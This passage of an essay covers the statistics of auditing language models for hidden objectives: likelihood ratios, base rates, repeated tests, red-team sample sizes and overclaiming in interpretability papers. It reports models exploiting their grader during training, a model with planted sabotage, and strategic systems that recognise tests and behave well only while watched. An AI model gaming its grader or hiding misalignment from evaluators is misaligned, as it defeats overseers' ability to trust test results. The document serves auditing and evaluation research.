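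A ranking of tools is more trustworthy when it holds in every stratum. If two tools were equally good and never tied, one of them would beat the other on all six training methods in only 1 in 32 studies. Such a result would therefore be reasonable evidence that the winning tool will also win on a seventh, similar method. If the order changes between strata, the report should give the order in each and not name an overall winner.

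Planted cases are more dependable for ruling out tools. A tool that can't find a strong behaviour after narrow fine-tuning, even with the original model available for comparison, will probably not find a weak one without those advantages. The exception is a tool that looks for something planting doesn't create, such as a link between a detail of the prompt and an odd response. Researchers should test such a tool on natural behaviour before discarding it.

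## What a positive result and a clean result are worth

When a developer tests a new model, nobody can look up whether the verdict is right. A verdict can only change how likely the developer should think a hidden objective is. The size of that change depends on the test's error rates, and the resulting probability also depends on how likely a hidden objective was before the test.

### From error rates to odds

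Let $D$ mean that the model has a hidden objective, and let $+$ be a flag. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of each possibility after a flag:

$$P(D \mid +) = \frac{P(+ \mid D)\,P(D)}{P(+)}, \qquad P(\text{not } D \mid +) = \frac{P(+ \mid \text{not } D)\,P(\text{not } D)}{P(+)}.$$

Dividing the left equation by the right one cancels $P(+)$ and leaves

$$\underbrace{\frac{P(D \mid +)}{P(\text{not } D \mid +)}}_{\text{posterior odds}} = \frac{Se}{1-Sp} \times \underbrace{\frac{P(D)}{P(\text{not } D)}}_{\text{prior odds}},$$

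because $P(+ \mid D)$ is the sensitivity $Se$ and $P(+ \mid \text{not } D)$ is the false-alarm rate $1 - Sp$. The same steps work for a clean result, so the two likelihood ratios are

$$LR_+ = \frac{Se}{1-Sp}, \qquad LR_- = \frac{1-Se}{Sp}.$$

In the invented example, a flag multiplies the odds by 17, as before, and a clean result multiplies them by $0.15/0.95 \approx 0.16$. If the prior probability is 10 percent, the odds are 1 to 9. A flag raises them to 17 to 9, a probability of 65 percent, and a clean result lowers them to 0.16 to 9, a probability of 1.7 percent.

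A ratio of 17 sounds like strong evidence, but most flags will be false if hidden objectives are rare. Suppose that 1 percent of 10,000 models have one:

| | Hidden objective | No hidden objective | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 85 | 495 | 580 |
| Not flagged | 15 | 9,405 | 9,420 |

Only 85 of the 580 flagged models, or about 15 percent, have a hidden objective. The test is no worse than before, but the share is low because there are 99 models without a hidden objective for every model with one.

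A high base rate, by contrast, makes a negative result less reliable. Broemeling reanalysed a study of 1,465 people who took an exercise test for coronary artery disease. A negative result multiplied the odds of disease by about 0.27, yet only about 61 percent of the people who tested negative were free of the disease. These figures imply that roughly 70 percent of the participants had it. In a group where 10 percent had it, the same negative result would leave about a 3 percent chance of disease.

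Broemeling finds the separate error rates more informative than the ratios, but both should be reported. A test with a sensitivity of 17 percent and a false-alarm rate of 1 percent also has an $LR_+$ of 17, but its $LR_-$ is 0.84, so a clean result is almost no evidence that the property being tested for is absent.

### How far off the ratios could be

The exact intervals for the example have lower bounds of 62 percent for sensitivity and 75 percent for specificity. At those bounds, a flag multiplies the odds by only about 2.5, and a clean result multiplies them by about 0.5. A clean result would then lower a 10 percent prior to about 5 percent instead of 1.7 percent.

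The shortcut of taking the lower end of both intervals can be too pessimistic. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* makes this point about upper limits on risk, where combining several limits gives a result more pessimistic than the stated 5 percent implies. The shortcut makes little difference in the example, where a standard approximate interval for the ratio itself runs from 2.5 to 116 for a flag and from 0.06 to 0.45 for a clean result. With very few cases, though, it can give absurd answers. In the saboteur exercise by Treutlein and colleagues, the lower limits of 29 percent for sensitivity and 16 percent for specificity would give an $LR_-$ of about 4.5, so clearing a model would make sabotage *more* likely. But if both rates were that low, an auditor would get all five models right only once in 1,600 tries.

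It can also be hard to tell which end of an interval is the cautious one. In *The First Positive*, Smith, Winkler and Fryback (2000) describe Casey, the first newborn to test positive in a screening programme after about 13,000 negative results. The suspected disorder affects perhaps 1 baby in 250,000. Nobody had seen a false alarm, and if the false-alarm rate were zero, Casey would certainly have the disorder. If the rate were at its upper 95 percent limit, 3 in 13,000, the probability would be only 1.7 percent. To get a usable answer, they started from a distribution of plausible false-alarm rates with a mean of 1 in 1,000. The 13,000 results lowered the mean to 1 in 14,000, which made the probability 5.3 percent. Two other starting distributions led to means of 1 in 2,300 and 1 in 30,000, which gave probabilities of about 0.9 and 11 percent. Follow-up tests showed that Casey was healthy.

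Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) point out in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* that a "conservative" upper limit on the false-alarm rate makes the disease look less likely. Similarly, a developer who uses the ratio of 2.5 for a flag lowers the risk of accusing a harmless model but raises the risk of releasing a dangerous one. For a verdict on a single new case, Winkler and colleagues recommend using the average of the plausible rates rather than either limit. If every sensitivity and every false-alarm rate is equally plausible at the start, the average sensitivity after the 40 known cases is 18/22 and the average false-alarm rate is 2/22. A flag then multiplies the odds by 9 and a clean result multiplies them by 0.2. Another common starting distribution gives 11.7 and 0.18, so the choice of starting distribution still matters with one false alarm in 20 controls.

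### A clean result when nobody knows the sensitivity

"We found no evidence of a hidden objective" is true of any clean result, but readers need the test's sensitivity to interpret it. If specificity is 95 percent, a clean result multiplies the odds of a hidden objective by 0.16 when sensitivity is 85 percent and by 0.53 when it is 50 percent. When sensitivity is 5 percent, a clean result leaves the odds unchanged, because the test flags models with and without a hidden objective equally often.

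Even a rough verbal estimate of sensitivity is much better than none. Anthropic, for example, thought its interpretability work on Claude Opus 4.6 was "likely" to catch active misaligned goals, but not inactive ones. If "likely" means 80 percent and false alarms are negligible, finding nothing multiplies the odds of an active misaligned goal by 0.2. If it means 60 percent, the factor is 0.4. For inactive goals, the factor is close to 1.

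Suppose, for illustration, that the prior probabilities of an active goal and an inactive goal are 5 percent each, and that an investigation catches 80 percent of active goals and no inactive ones. A clean result lowers the total probability of a goal from 10 percent to about 6 percent, and five sixths of what remains is the probability of an inactive goal. Another investigation of the same kind would therefore add little, even if it were independent of the first.

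### Running the same test again

If two clean results in the example were independent, they would multiply the odds by $0.158^2 = 0.025$, and a 10 percent prior would fall to 0.3 percent. But the test may miss the same three planted models every time, because their objectives leave no trace in what it measures. Further clean results would then add no information about whether the model has an objective, and the probability would stay at 1.7 percent however many times the test was run.

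The runs in AuditBench lie between these extremes. When Sheshadri and colleagues gave the investigator summaries from the automated auditor Petri as well as chat, its successes on animal welfare fell from 60 to 37 of 64 runs, but those on deference to users rose from 17 to 41. Suppose that a model has one of these two behaviours, with equal probability, and that all four models with a given behaviour are equally hard to audit:

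| Procedure | Chance of missing the behaviour | Chance if runs were independent |
|---|---|---|
| One run with chat | 40% | 40% |
| Two runs with chat | 27% | 16% |
| Ten runs with chat | 2.3% | 0.01% |
| One with chat, one with Petri summaries | 15% | 16% |

After ten failures, the behaviour is almost certainly deference, which the investigator is still poor at finding. Adding a run with a different tool works much better than repeating the chat run, because the two set-ups tend to miss different behaviours. Repeated misses are probably more likely than the table shows, since the four models with each behaviour also differ from one another.

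These probabilities cover only missed detections. Each additional run can also produce a false alarm, so researchers who plan to run a test five times should apply the whole five-run procedure to planted models and controls, and calculate its likelihood ratios from those results.

### Many clean results and a rare behaviour

So far the unit has been a whole model, but researchers often examine many responses from one model and want to know how common a behaviour could be if they never see it. If the behaviour occurs in a share $p$ of responses, the chance that $n$ independent responses contain none is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 percent upper limit on $p$ is therefore $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, or about $3/n$, the same as for false alarms on $n$ clean controls.

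Hanley and Lippman-Hand popularised this "rule of three" in a 1983 medical article, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*. In one of their examples, which Winkler and colleagues discuss, a dye used in X-ray imaging causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. Doctors try a new dye on 167 patients, and none reacts. The upper limit on the new dye's risk is $3/167$, or 1.8 percent, which is twelve times the known risk of the old dye. With the old dye, the chance of seeing no reactions in 167 patients would be about 78 percent.

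The rule of three assumes that researchers notice every occurrence of the behavior. If a probe flags only a share $Se$ of occurrences (its sensitivity), the upper limit on the behavior's rate becomes roughly $3/(n \cdot Se)$. With no flags in 1,000 responses, the limit is 0.35 percent for a probe with 85 percent sensitivity and 3 percent for one with 10 percent. If the sensitivity is unknown, a clean result sets no limit. A completely clean record can even suggest a fault in the test, because a probe with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent would flag none of 1,000 harmless responses only about once in 23,000 tries.

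Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this arithmetic to red-team evaluations, in which testers try to make a model produce harmful output. To compare a higher harm rate $p_1$ with a lower one $p_0$, she calculates the likelihood ratio for $n$ clean prompts:

$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}\right)^n.$$

A clean result on 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench collection, is 0.77 times as likely at a harm rate of 0.1 percent as at 0.05 percent. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely before the test would still give the higher one a probability of 43 percent afterward. The evidence is weak mainly because 520 prompts are too few for rates this low, though the closeness of the two rates also contributes. Even if the 0.1 percent rate were compared with a model that never produces harm, the ratio would be 0.59.

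A clean result is much stronger evidence about common harms than about rare ones. A clean result on the same 520 prompts is 0.07 times as likely at a rate of 1 percent as at 0.5 percent. Even one harmful answer among the 520 would favour the lower rate, because a rate of 1 percent predicts about five. Shifting the odds tenfold from a given rate towards half that rate takes 458 clean prompts when the given rate is 1 percent, 4,602 at 0.1 percent and 46,049 at 0.01 percent.

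Better elicitation can replace some of this volume. Kaur writes $q_1$ for the chance that a procedure elicits harm from an unsafe model and $q_0$ for the chance that it does so from an acceptable one. A failed attempt has a likelihood ratio of $(1-q_1)/(1-q_0)$, the same formula as $LR_-$. With $q_1 = 0.9$ and $q_0 = 0.1$, the ratio is 0.11. With both at 0.9, it is 1, so a failed attempt is no evidence of safety. The attack success rate on unsafe models is 0.9 in both cases, so that rate alone can't distinguish the two procedures. Likewise, sensitivity on planted models isn't enough to determine how much a clean result is worth.

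Kaur also warns against counting every prompt in an adaptive attack as a trial. An expert who sends a hundred messages, each depending on the last answer, has made one attempt. The same applies to an interpretability researcher who examines a hundred SAE features, choosing each one based on what the previous ones showed.

Even properly separate trials can all fail for the same reason. In *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) imagine a coding assistant with a 50 percent chance of being misaligned. If a misaligned assistant writes insecure code in 1 percent of tests, independently each time, then passing 1,000 tests lowers that chance to less than 1 in 20,000. They call this argument naive because it treats the assistant's behaviour as fixed, whereas a strategic system might recognise the tests and behave well in all of them.

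If a share $s$ of misaligned assistants would do that, the likelihood ratio after $n$ clean tests is

$$s + (1-s)\,0.99^n,$$

which can never fall below $s$. With $s = 0.1$, the 1,000 tests lower the probability of misalignment from 50 to 9 percent, and a million more would leave it there.

### When nobody knows the prior

Nobody has counted natural hidden objectives, so any base rate for them is a guess. Researchers can still report the likelihood ratios, which do not depend on the base rate as long as the kinds of cases stay the same, and let readers apply their own priors. A short table saves them the arithmetic. This one uses the point estimates for the invented example and, in brackets, the pessimistic ratios of 2.5 and 0.5:

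| Prior probability | After a flag | After a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.7% (0.25%) | 0.02% (0.05%) |
| 1% | 15% (2.5%) | 0.16% (0.5%) |
| 10% | 65% (22%) | 1.7% (5%) |
| 50% | 94% (71%) | 14% (33%) |

Medical papers use the same format. *Diagnostic Accuracy and Clinical Utility of Salivary Biomarkers*, a meta-analysis of saliva tests for mouth cancer, gives likelihood ratios of 2 and 0.47 and applies them to four priors from 0.01 to 40 percent. A positive result raises a 10 percent prior to 21 percent and a 40 percent prior to 62 percent. A ratio of exactly 2 would raise them to 18 and 57 percent, so the unrounded ratio was probably about 2.4. Papers should give ratios to at least two significant figures, or readers with other priors will get the wrong answer.

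A developer who has to make a decision may not need a precise prior. In Kaur's version of a standard decision rule, if releasing an unsafe model would cost $L$ times as much as delaying a safe one, the developer should release only when the odds that the model is unsafe are at most $1/L$. After a clean result, this means that the prior odds must be at most

$$\frac{1}{L \times LR_-}.$$

With $L = 100$, the highest acceptable prior is about 1 percent without a test. After a clean result, it rises to about 6 percent using the point estimate, or 2 percent using the pessimistic estimate. People who disagree about whether the prior is 0.1 or 1 percent can therefore agree to release the model. If their estimates are 3 and 5 percent, the decision depends on how well the researchers measured the test's performance, and testing it on more known cases could settle the disagreement.

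### Including doubt about transfer

A serious objection to publishing a likelihood ratio is that it looks like a property of the test, although it was measured on planted cases. A reader who multiplies the prior odds by 0.16 assumes, perhaps without noticing, that the test detects natural objectives as often as planted ones. Sheshadri and colleagues advise against assuming that results carry over even from one kind of planted model to another, because nobody knows which kind best matches the difficulty of auditing future systems.

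Researchers can express this doubt as a range. Suppose they think sensitivity to natural objectives could be between 20 and 85 percent, while specificity stays at 95 percent. A clean result then multiplies the odds by between 0.16 and 0.84, which lowers a 10 percent prior to between 1.7 and 8.6 percent.

They can also assign a probability to the test failing on natural objectives. If there is an even chance that it flags them no more often than controls, its average sensitivity is $(0.85 + 0.05)/2 = 0.45$. The likelihood ratio for a flag falls from 17 to 9, and the ratio for a clean result rises from 0.16 to 0.58. From a 10 percent prior, a flag still raises the probability to 50 percent, but a clean result lowers it only to 6 percent. Doubt about transfer therefore weakens clean results much more than flags, provided the false-alarm rate stays at 5 percent. That rate may be higher, because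 harmless but unusual training could trigger the test. At a false-alarm rate of 20 percent, the ratio for a flag would be only about 4, even with the full 85 percent sensitivity.

Testing more planted cases can't remove doubt about whether the test detects natural objectives. If the probability that it can't detect them is $t$, the ratio for a clean result is at least $t$, even if the test never misses a planted model. The value of $t$ is a judgement, and researchers with the same data may choose very different values. A report should therefore give the ratio calculated from the counts, the range after allowing for transfer, and the assumptions behind that range, so that readers who disagree can apply their own assumptions to the same counts.

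## How papers claim more than their validation shows

Many readers learn about a test only from a paper's abstract, where words such as "encodes" or "the circuit" can imply more than the experiments showed. Several groups have tried to count how often this happens.

### What the surveys counted

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, examined 186 claims from 50 papers on model internals. They sorted both the claims and the methods behind them into three levels, taken from Judea Pearl's work on causation:

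- Association: two things occur together. If a probe predicts refusals from a layer's activations, refusal can be read from that layer.
- Intervention: changing one thing changes another. Researchers alter the activations, and the model refuses more often across a set of prompts.
- Counterfactual: what would have happened in a particular case. On one prompt where the model gave harmful help, would different activations have made it refuse?

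The top level also includes claims that a mechanism is necessary or unique. A claim has a gap if its wording belongs to a higher level than its method. For example, "the model encodes X" counts as a top-level claim, so it is two levels too high if the only evidence is a probe. Of the 185 claims that could be scored, 99 had a gap (53.5 percent, with a 95 percent interval of about 44 to 63 percent), and 23 of those were two levels too high.

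The figure depends heavily on how one reads a few common words. Many researchers use "encodes" to mean only "can be decoded from". The same paper's checklist for authors treats "X encodes Y" as a claim of association, so a probing claim could pass the checklist and still count as a two-level gap in the survey. Joshi and colleagues also scored "may encode" at the same level as "encodes". When they reclassified 12 claims whose gap came only from a conventional verb or the word "the", the share fell to 47 percent.

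A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, did the main coding under human supervision. Seven models, including Opus 4.5, then coded every claim from a fixed prompt. Each found gaps in between 34 and 66 percent of claims, with Opus 4.5 finding them in 42 percent this time. Measured by Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, their agreement was 0.66 for the level of the method and 0.56 for the level of the claim. The second figure missed the target of 0.6 the researchers set in advance. Models trained on similar text may share mistakes, so even high agreement wouldn't show that the coding was right.

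Joshi and colleagues warn against citing the gap rate as evidence that interpretability findings are untrustworthy. The rate measures how a reader could interpret the wording, and a result can be sound even if its description is too strong. For example, Joshi and colleagues illustrate overstated language with a paper they don't name, and several groups have replicated that paper's findings.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, looked at what papers leave out. An identification assumption is something that must be true for an experiment to support a causal claim. If researchers replace a component's activation and the output changes, for instance, they usually assume that the replacement did not switch on some other pathway that is normally inactive. Lin and Liu coded ten papers on four dimensions:

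| Dimension | Result in ten papers |
|---|---|
| Does the abstract make a causal claim and name the basis for it? | 0 did both, 2 made an explicit claim without a basis, 8 only implied one |
| Does the main text state the assumptions? | 0 in a dedicated section, 6 partly, 4 not at all |
| Does the paper test whether an assumption could fail? | 0 yes, 3 partly, 7 no |
| Does a validation score stand in for the assumptions? | 5 yes, 3 partly, 2 no |

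The two papers that separated what they validated from what they assumed were both critiques of existing methods. One person did the coding, and the ten papers were chosen deliberately, so these counts are not estimates for the whole field.

In an extension to 30 papers, two coders found a validation score substituted for assumptions in 19 or 26 papers, depending on how their disagreements were settled. They found no dedicated section on assumptions in any of the 30, but this result means little because they read only abstracts and basic details such as the title and venue, which can't show whether the main text has such a section. That leaves the original ten papers, none of which had one. Even if those ten were a random sample, that result would be compatible with a true rate of up to 26 percent.

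The largest survey covers a neighbouring field, the interpretation of models trained on biological data such as DNA sequences. Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Position: Genomic Model Research Must Move Beyond Anecdotal Evaluation of Interpretability Methods*, had a language model extract information from 3,575 papers published between 2010 and 2025. One of the researchers checked 100 papers by hand and agreed with the model 98 percent of the time. In 86 percent of the papers, researchers used a single interpretability method. Nearly half relied on judging by eye whether the output made sense, and only 2.8 percent tested an interpretation in a laboratory. Most papers reported one to three successes and typically did not mention whether other cases had failed.

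Headline figures from such surveys can depend on the denominator. The figure in the title of *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) is a share of all the papers that a broad keyword search found. Among the 237 relevant papers whose wording suggested a claim about human users, 54 percent included a human evaluation. Surveys of published text also miss work that researchers did but didn't report. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026) acknowledges that its audit of the methods sections of five papers on SAEs cannot detect unreported controls.

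None of these surveys measures how often papers report sensitivity and specificity together, and the three-level scheme wouldn't detect their absence. A paper that says its probe "predicts" deception claims an association and shows one, so under the scheme there is no gap between claim and evidence, even if the paper never gives a false-alarm rate. To measure how often papers report both, someone would have to record, for papers that propose a detection test, the number of positives and negatives, both error rates, and whether the threshold was fixed in advance.

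### A few successes become general reliability

Zhou and colleagues also ran a benchmark that shows how misleading a few good examples can be. The models predict whether a protein called a transcription factor binds to a stretch of DNA, and interpretability methods score how much each DNA position contributed to the prediction. Laboratory data show where the protein actually binds. The benchmark covers three models, five interpretability methods and five transcription factors.

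The methods often disagreed about the same prediction. No pair of methods had an average rank correlation above 0.373, and the pair with the most similar top 20 positions shared about 13 of them. On one model, the region that each method scored highest typically overlapped more than half of the true site for the factor CTCF. For MAX, which the researchers had chosen as an easy case, the typical overlap was only 20 to 40 percent. For SP1 and TBP, it was close to zero. It was still easy to find individual sequences where a method highlighted exactly the right place.

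Some of these failures may come from the models rather than the explanations. SP1 and TBP bind in regions with an unusual mix of DNA letters, and a model could predict binding from that mix without locating the binding site. An explanation that pointed to the surrounding letters would then describe the model correctly but score zero when compared with the actual site.

Showing only successes hides the failure rate almost completely. If a method works 10 percent of the time and a researcher tries it on 50 cases, they have an 89 percent chance of getting at least three successes to publish. A reader can interpret those three only if the paper also reports that the researcher tried 50 cases.

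### Decodable becomes used by the model

A probe can read information that the model itself hardly uses. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) took a probe that reads from Gemma-2-9B's activations whether a statement is true. They instructed the model to answer deceptively and used a sparse autoencoder to split its activations into features. They ranked the features by how closely each lined up with the probe, and separately by how strongly the model's "True" or "False" answer responded to that feature. The top 100 features on each list had only 12 in common.

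Removing features that ranked high on both lists changed up to 27 percent of the model's answers, compared with 6 percent for features that ranked high only for the probe and 1 percent for random features. The contrast was weaker when the researchers ranked features on half of the statements and tested on the other half. Removing the shared features then changed 12.2 percent of answers, removing the probe-only features changed 8.5 percent, and removing random features changed 1.0 percent. The paper's statement that the probe-only features shift the probe's reading "without changing behavior" is therefore too strong, because they had clearly more effect than random features, though less than the shared ones.

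In a second example, *Representation Without Control* (2026) reports a direction in Gemma's activations that showed whether an earlier gain or loss had been realised. But pushing the activations along that direction did not reliably change how much risk the model took.

This kind of overclaim may be harmless for a detector. A probe that catches lies at a known rate with few false alarms is useful even if the model never uses the signal the probe detects. Whether the model uses that signal matters when someone explains the model's behaviour, tries to change it, or expects the probe to work in new conditions. In new conditions, a signal the model doesn't use could more easily disappear while the behaviour stays the same.

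### One circuit becomes the circuit

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) explains that standard circuit discovery methods average their scores over all the examples of a task and then output a single circuit. They therefore cannot show that the model handles some examples differently.

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for alternative circuits for the task of working out who receives something. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96. Each performed the task with 100 percent accuracy when every other connection was set to zero. Removing either one from the full model lowered accuracy to about 46 percent, roughly chance, so both would pass the usual checks. The researchers eventually found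 20 good circuits for this task.

This shows that passing the checks can't establish that a circuit is the only one. It doesn't prove that the intact model relies on all of these circuits, because the search rewarded circuits for being different and running a circuit alone is far from how the model normally works.

A circuit may also not be specific to its task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for six tasks, such as addition, in five models. When the circuits consisted of large components and came from one common discovery method, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit did. With a second discovery method, the difference was 5.4 points. The two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.23 (shared components divided by all components in either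 circuit), while the first method's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56.

A paper that tests a circuit only on its own task has the same weakness as a detection study without controls. Removing an "addition circuit" may well damage addition, but so might removing many other parts of the model.

### Average accuracy becomes detection of rare cases

An overall score can hide a group of cases on which a test barely works. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) compares detectors on two kinds of hallucination (false statements that a model presents as fact). In the first, the false answer has little to do with what the model has learned about the subject. In the second, the answer draws on real associations with the subject, and the model's internal states are much like those behind correct answers.

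At a threshold of 0.9, the detector for the first kind of hallucination had a sensitivity above 83 percent and a specificity above 96 percent. For the second kind, the figures were 43 and 77 percent, so a flag multiplied the odds of a hallucination by only about 1.9. If a detector with these two sensitivities were tested on nine hallucinations of the first kind for every one of the second, its overall sensitivity would be about 79 percent. That figure alone would not show that the detector missed most hallucinations of the second kind, which are harder to detect and likely to seem plausible to a human reader.

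A paper can be easy to misread even when it states this limit. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) reports AUROC and sensitivity at a default threshold for lie detection, and leaves performance at strict false-alarm rates to future work. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) reports sensitivity at a 1 percent false-alarm rate, and notes that this measure can matter more than AUROC where monitoring is costly. Such a result still depends on setting the threshold correctly, and Cooney and colleagues had to correct a published threshold.

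### No finding becomes absence

In the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic reported "no indicators of coherent dangerous misaligned goals" pursued across contexts. This is a careful description of what the company found, but restating it as "the model has no such goals" is an overclaim.

*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique posted on LessWrong, uses the card's figures to show how much a method can miss. During training, an automated grader scores the model's work. Anthropic's review of the transcripts found that in about 0.1 percent of episodes, the model speculated in writing about satisfying the grader in ways that departed from the purpose of the task. In about 0.5 percent of sampled episodes, a tool that translates activations into words found signs that the model was adapting its behaviour to exploit the grader. In about 5 percent, it found signs that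 the model was simply aware of a grader.

The critique treats 0.5 percent as the fairer figure to compare with 0.1 percent, but even that comparison is rough. Anthropic says the 0.5 percent depends on how the tool is prompted and includes cases Anthropic considers harmless. Some of what the tool reports could also be made up. Still, anyone reading only the transcripts would have had little reason to suspect a higher rate.

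*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) gives a short proof that a probe can show that a distinction is present in a model's representations, but can show that it is absent only if the probe preserves every difference between representations. Let $\phi(s)$ be the model's internal representation of a situation $s$, and $p$ a probe that reads it. If $p(\phi(s_1)) \neq p(\phi(s_2))$, the representations must differ. If the two readings are equal, the representations may be the same, or the probe may have lost the difference between them.

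The same problem affects SAEs, since a feature labelled "deception" may fire on only some deceptive texts. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) describes a way to check this without relying on the label. A language model writes new texts similar to those that activate a feature, and the researchers count how often the feature fires on them. Finding no effect after removing a component is just as ambiguous because, as Lin and Liu point out, the information may be spread over many components.

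A measured detection rate is usually enough to make a decision, even without proof of absence. *CleanScore* (2026), which audits benchmarks rather than model internals, shows how to report one. The audit checks whether a model does better on the published version of a question than on rewritten versions, which would suggest that it had seen the published one. To measure how often the audit detects such an advantage, the study added artificial advantages of known sizes to real results. With 100 questions, the audit never detected an advantage of up to ten percentage points, and it detected a twenty-point advantage only 4 percent of the time. Because the paper reports these rates, readers can tell that a clean result from an audit that small is almost no evidence that the model hadn't seen the questions.

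### Wording that the evidence supports

The left column gives wording that a paper or its readers might use, and the right column gives a sentence that the evidence in each example would support.

| Overclaim | Supported sentence |
|---|---|
| "These methods reveal binding sites." | "On one model, all five methods typically overlapped more than half of the CTCF site, but almost none of the SP1 or TBP site." |
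| "The model uses this truth direction." | "A probe can read truth from this layer. Removing the 16 features most aligned with it changed 6 percent of answers, against 1 percent for random features." |
| "This is the circuit for the task." | "This circuit performs the task alone. So does at least one other, which shares 96 of its 1,158 connections." |
| "The detector catches hallucinations." | "At this threshold, sensitivity is above 83 percent for one kind of hallucination and 43 percent for the other, with false-alarm rates below 4 percent and of 23 percent." |
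| "The model rarely tries to exploit its grader." | "We saw this in 0.1 percent of episodes from the text and possibly 0.5 percent from the activations. We do not know how many cases both methods missed." |

All five are longer than the claims they replace, but most would still fit in an abstract.

### How well the usual defences work

Some of the 53.5 percent can fairly be defended on the grounds that exploratory research needs loose language. Researchers have to call a newly found group of components something, and "the circuit" may simply mean "the circuit we found". This defence would be more convincing if the strong wording appeared mainly where space is short, but Joshi and colleagues found gaps in 53.3 percent of claims in abstracts and 52.9 percent of claims elsewhere. It also doesn't excuse leaving out failures, because researchers can record how many cases they tried and still explore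 as freely as before.

Another defence is that the field is young and hasn't settled its vocabulary. The disagreement among the seven models supports this, since all seven agreed on the level of only 34 percent of claims. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, think that a new field benefits from starting out free-form, but that interpretability now has enough experience to begin setting standards. They describe two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism. A third paper eventually showed that both were partly right, but that their methods had made the results impossible to compare.

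The field's youth is a weaker excuse for leaving out error rates, because statistics already has established terms for them, sensitivity and specificity. Time alone may not help either, since the genomics survey covers fifteen years of papers and most of them reported only a few successes.

The most serious defence comes from researchers who judge methods by their usefulness. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved away from reverse-engineering whole models. The team now works on practical safety problems and measures progress on proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for the real goal. One such task might be discovering a model organism's hidden goal.

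This largely answers two of the five criticisms. If a method finds hidden goals reliably, it doesn't matter much whether the model uses the exact direction that a probe reads, or whether a second circuit exists. Practical aims may also encourage more modest wording. In the survey by Joshi and colleagues, an average of 35 percent of claims in applied papers had a gap, compared with 64 percent in papers on circuit discovery, though only 7 of the papers were applied.

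Showing that a method is useful doesn't address the other three criticisms, because a score on a proxy task is also a count of successes on known cases. The score still needs negative cases, separate results for hard cases, and evidence that it carries over to cases nobody planted. *Balancing rigor and utility*, a sympathetic review of the pragmatic approach, warns that the more researchers optimise for a proxy task, the less that task may represent the real goal.

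Interpretability's past successes are also a poor guide to its detection power. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* defends the field by listing improvements it credits to interpretability, including a 2013 image classifier that was the best of its time. Anyone could confirm that improvement by measuring the classifier's accuracy, whether or not the interpretation behind it was correct, but no such measurement can confirm a verdict that a new model has no hidden objective. The list also leaves out how many attempts produced nothing.

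Joshi and colleagues reply to the pragmatists that success on a proxy task justifies a wider conclusion only if it rules out other explanations that would succeed on the proxy but fail on the real goal. This seems too strict as a general rule. Doctors use some tests whose mechanism they don't fully understand, because large studies on varied patients have shown that the tests work. But those studies include patients who had the disease, and there are no such cases yet for natural hidden objectives, so pragmatic researchers can't rely on a track record alone. They need either varied planted cases that plausibly resemble natural ones or some understanding of why the method should keep working.

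## Writing the report, with a completed example

Overclaims are easier to spot when every paper gives the same basic facts about its test. Since 2003, medicine has had a standard list of such facts called STARD (Standards for Reporting Diagnostic Accuracy). The current version dates from 2015, and more than 300 journals endorse it, according to the EQUATOR Network's *The STARD reporting guideline for writing diagnostic accuracy study articles*.

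### Existing standards

*STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015) lists 30 items, including the test's intended use, how researchers found the participants, whether they chose the cut-off in advance, and a table of test results against the reference standard. Nearly all of these apply to interpretability if we treat models or transcripts as the participants. STARD-AI, an extension for AI systems that diagnose patients, appeared in September 2025 (EQUATOR Network, *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*, 2025). According to *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology*, it adds items on where the data came from, who labelled them and how the system performed on outside data.

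STARD seems to have improved reporting only slightly. After the 2003 version, papers reported an average of 1.4 more items. The journal *Radiology* made the checklist mandatory in 2016, and *Has the quality of reporting improved since it became mandatory* (Stahl, Tietz and colleagues, 2023) found that the median number of items reported there rose from 18 of 29 in 2015 to 19.5 in 2019. *European Radiology* only encouraged authors to use the checklist, and *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting* (Stahl, Tietz and colleagues, 2022) found that its average rose from 15.1 to 16.3. Neither study had a comparison group, so some of the improvement might have happened anyway. In heart imaging, *Quality of reporting in cardiac MRI, CT and SPECT diagnostic accuracy studies* found that good reporting was more closely associated with a journal's impact factor than with whether its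 instructions mentioned STARD.

By 2019, 26 of 27 papers in *Radiology* had a diagram of how participants moved through the study, up from 15 of 39. But only 3 of the 27 gave the two-by-two table of results, which is the most useful item for readers, and that share had barely improved. An interpretability standard should therefore put the raw counts where any reader would notice if they were missing.

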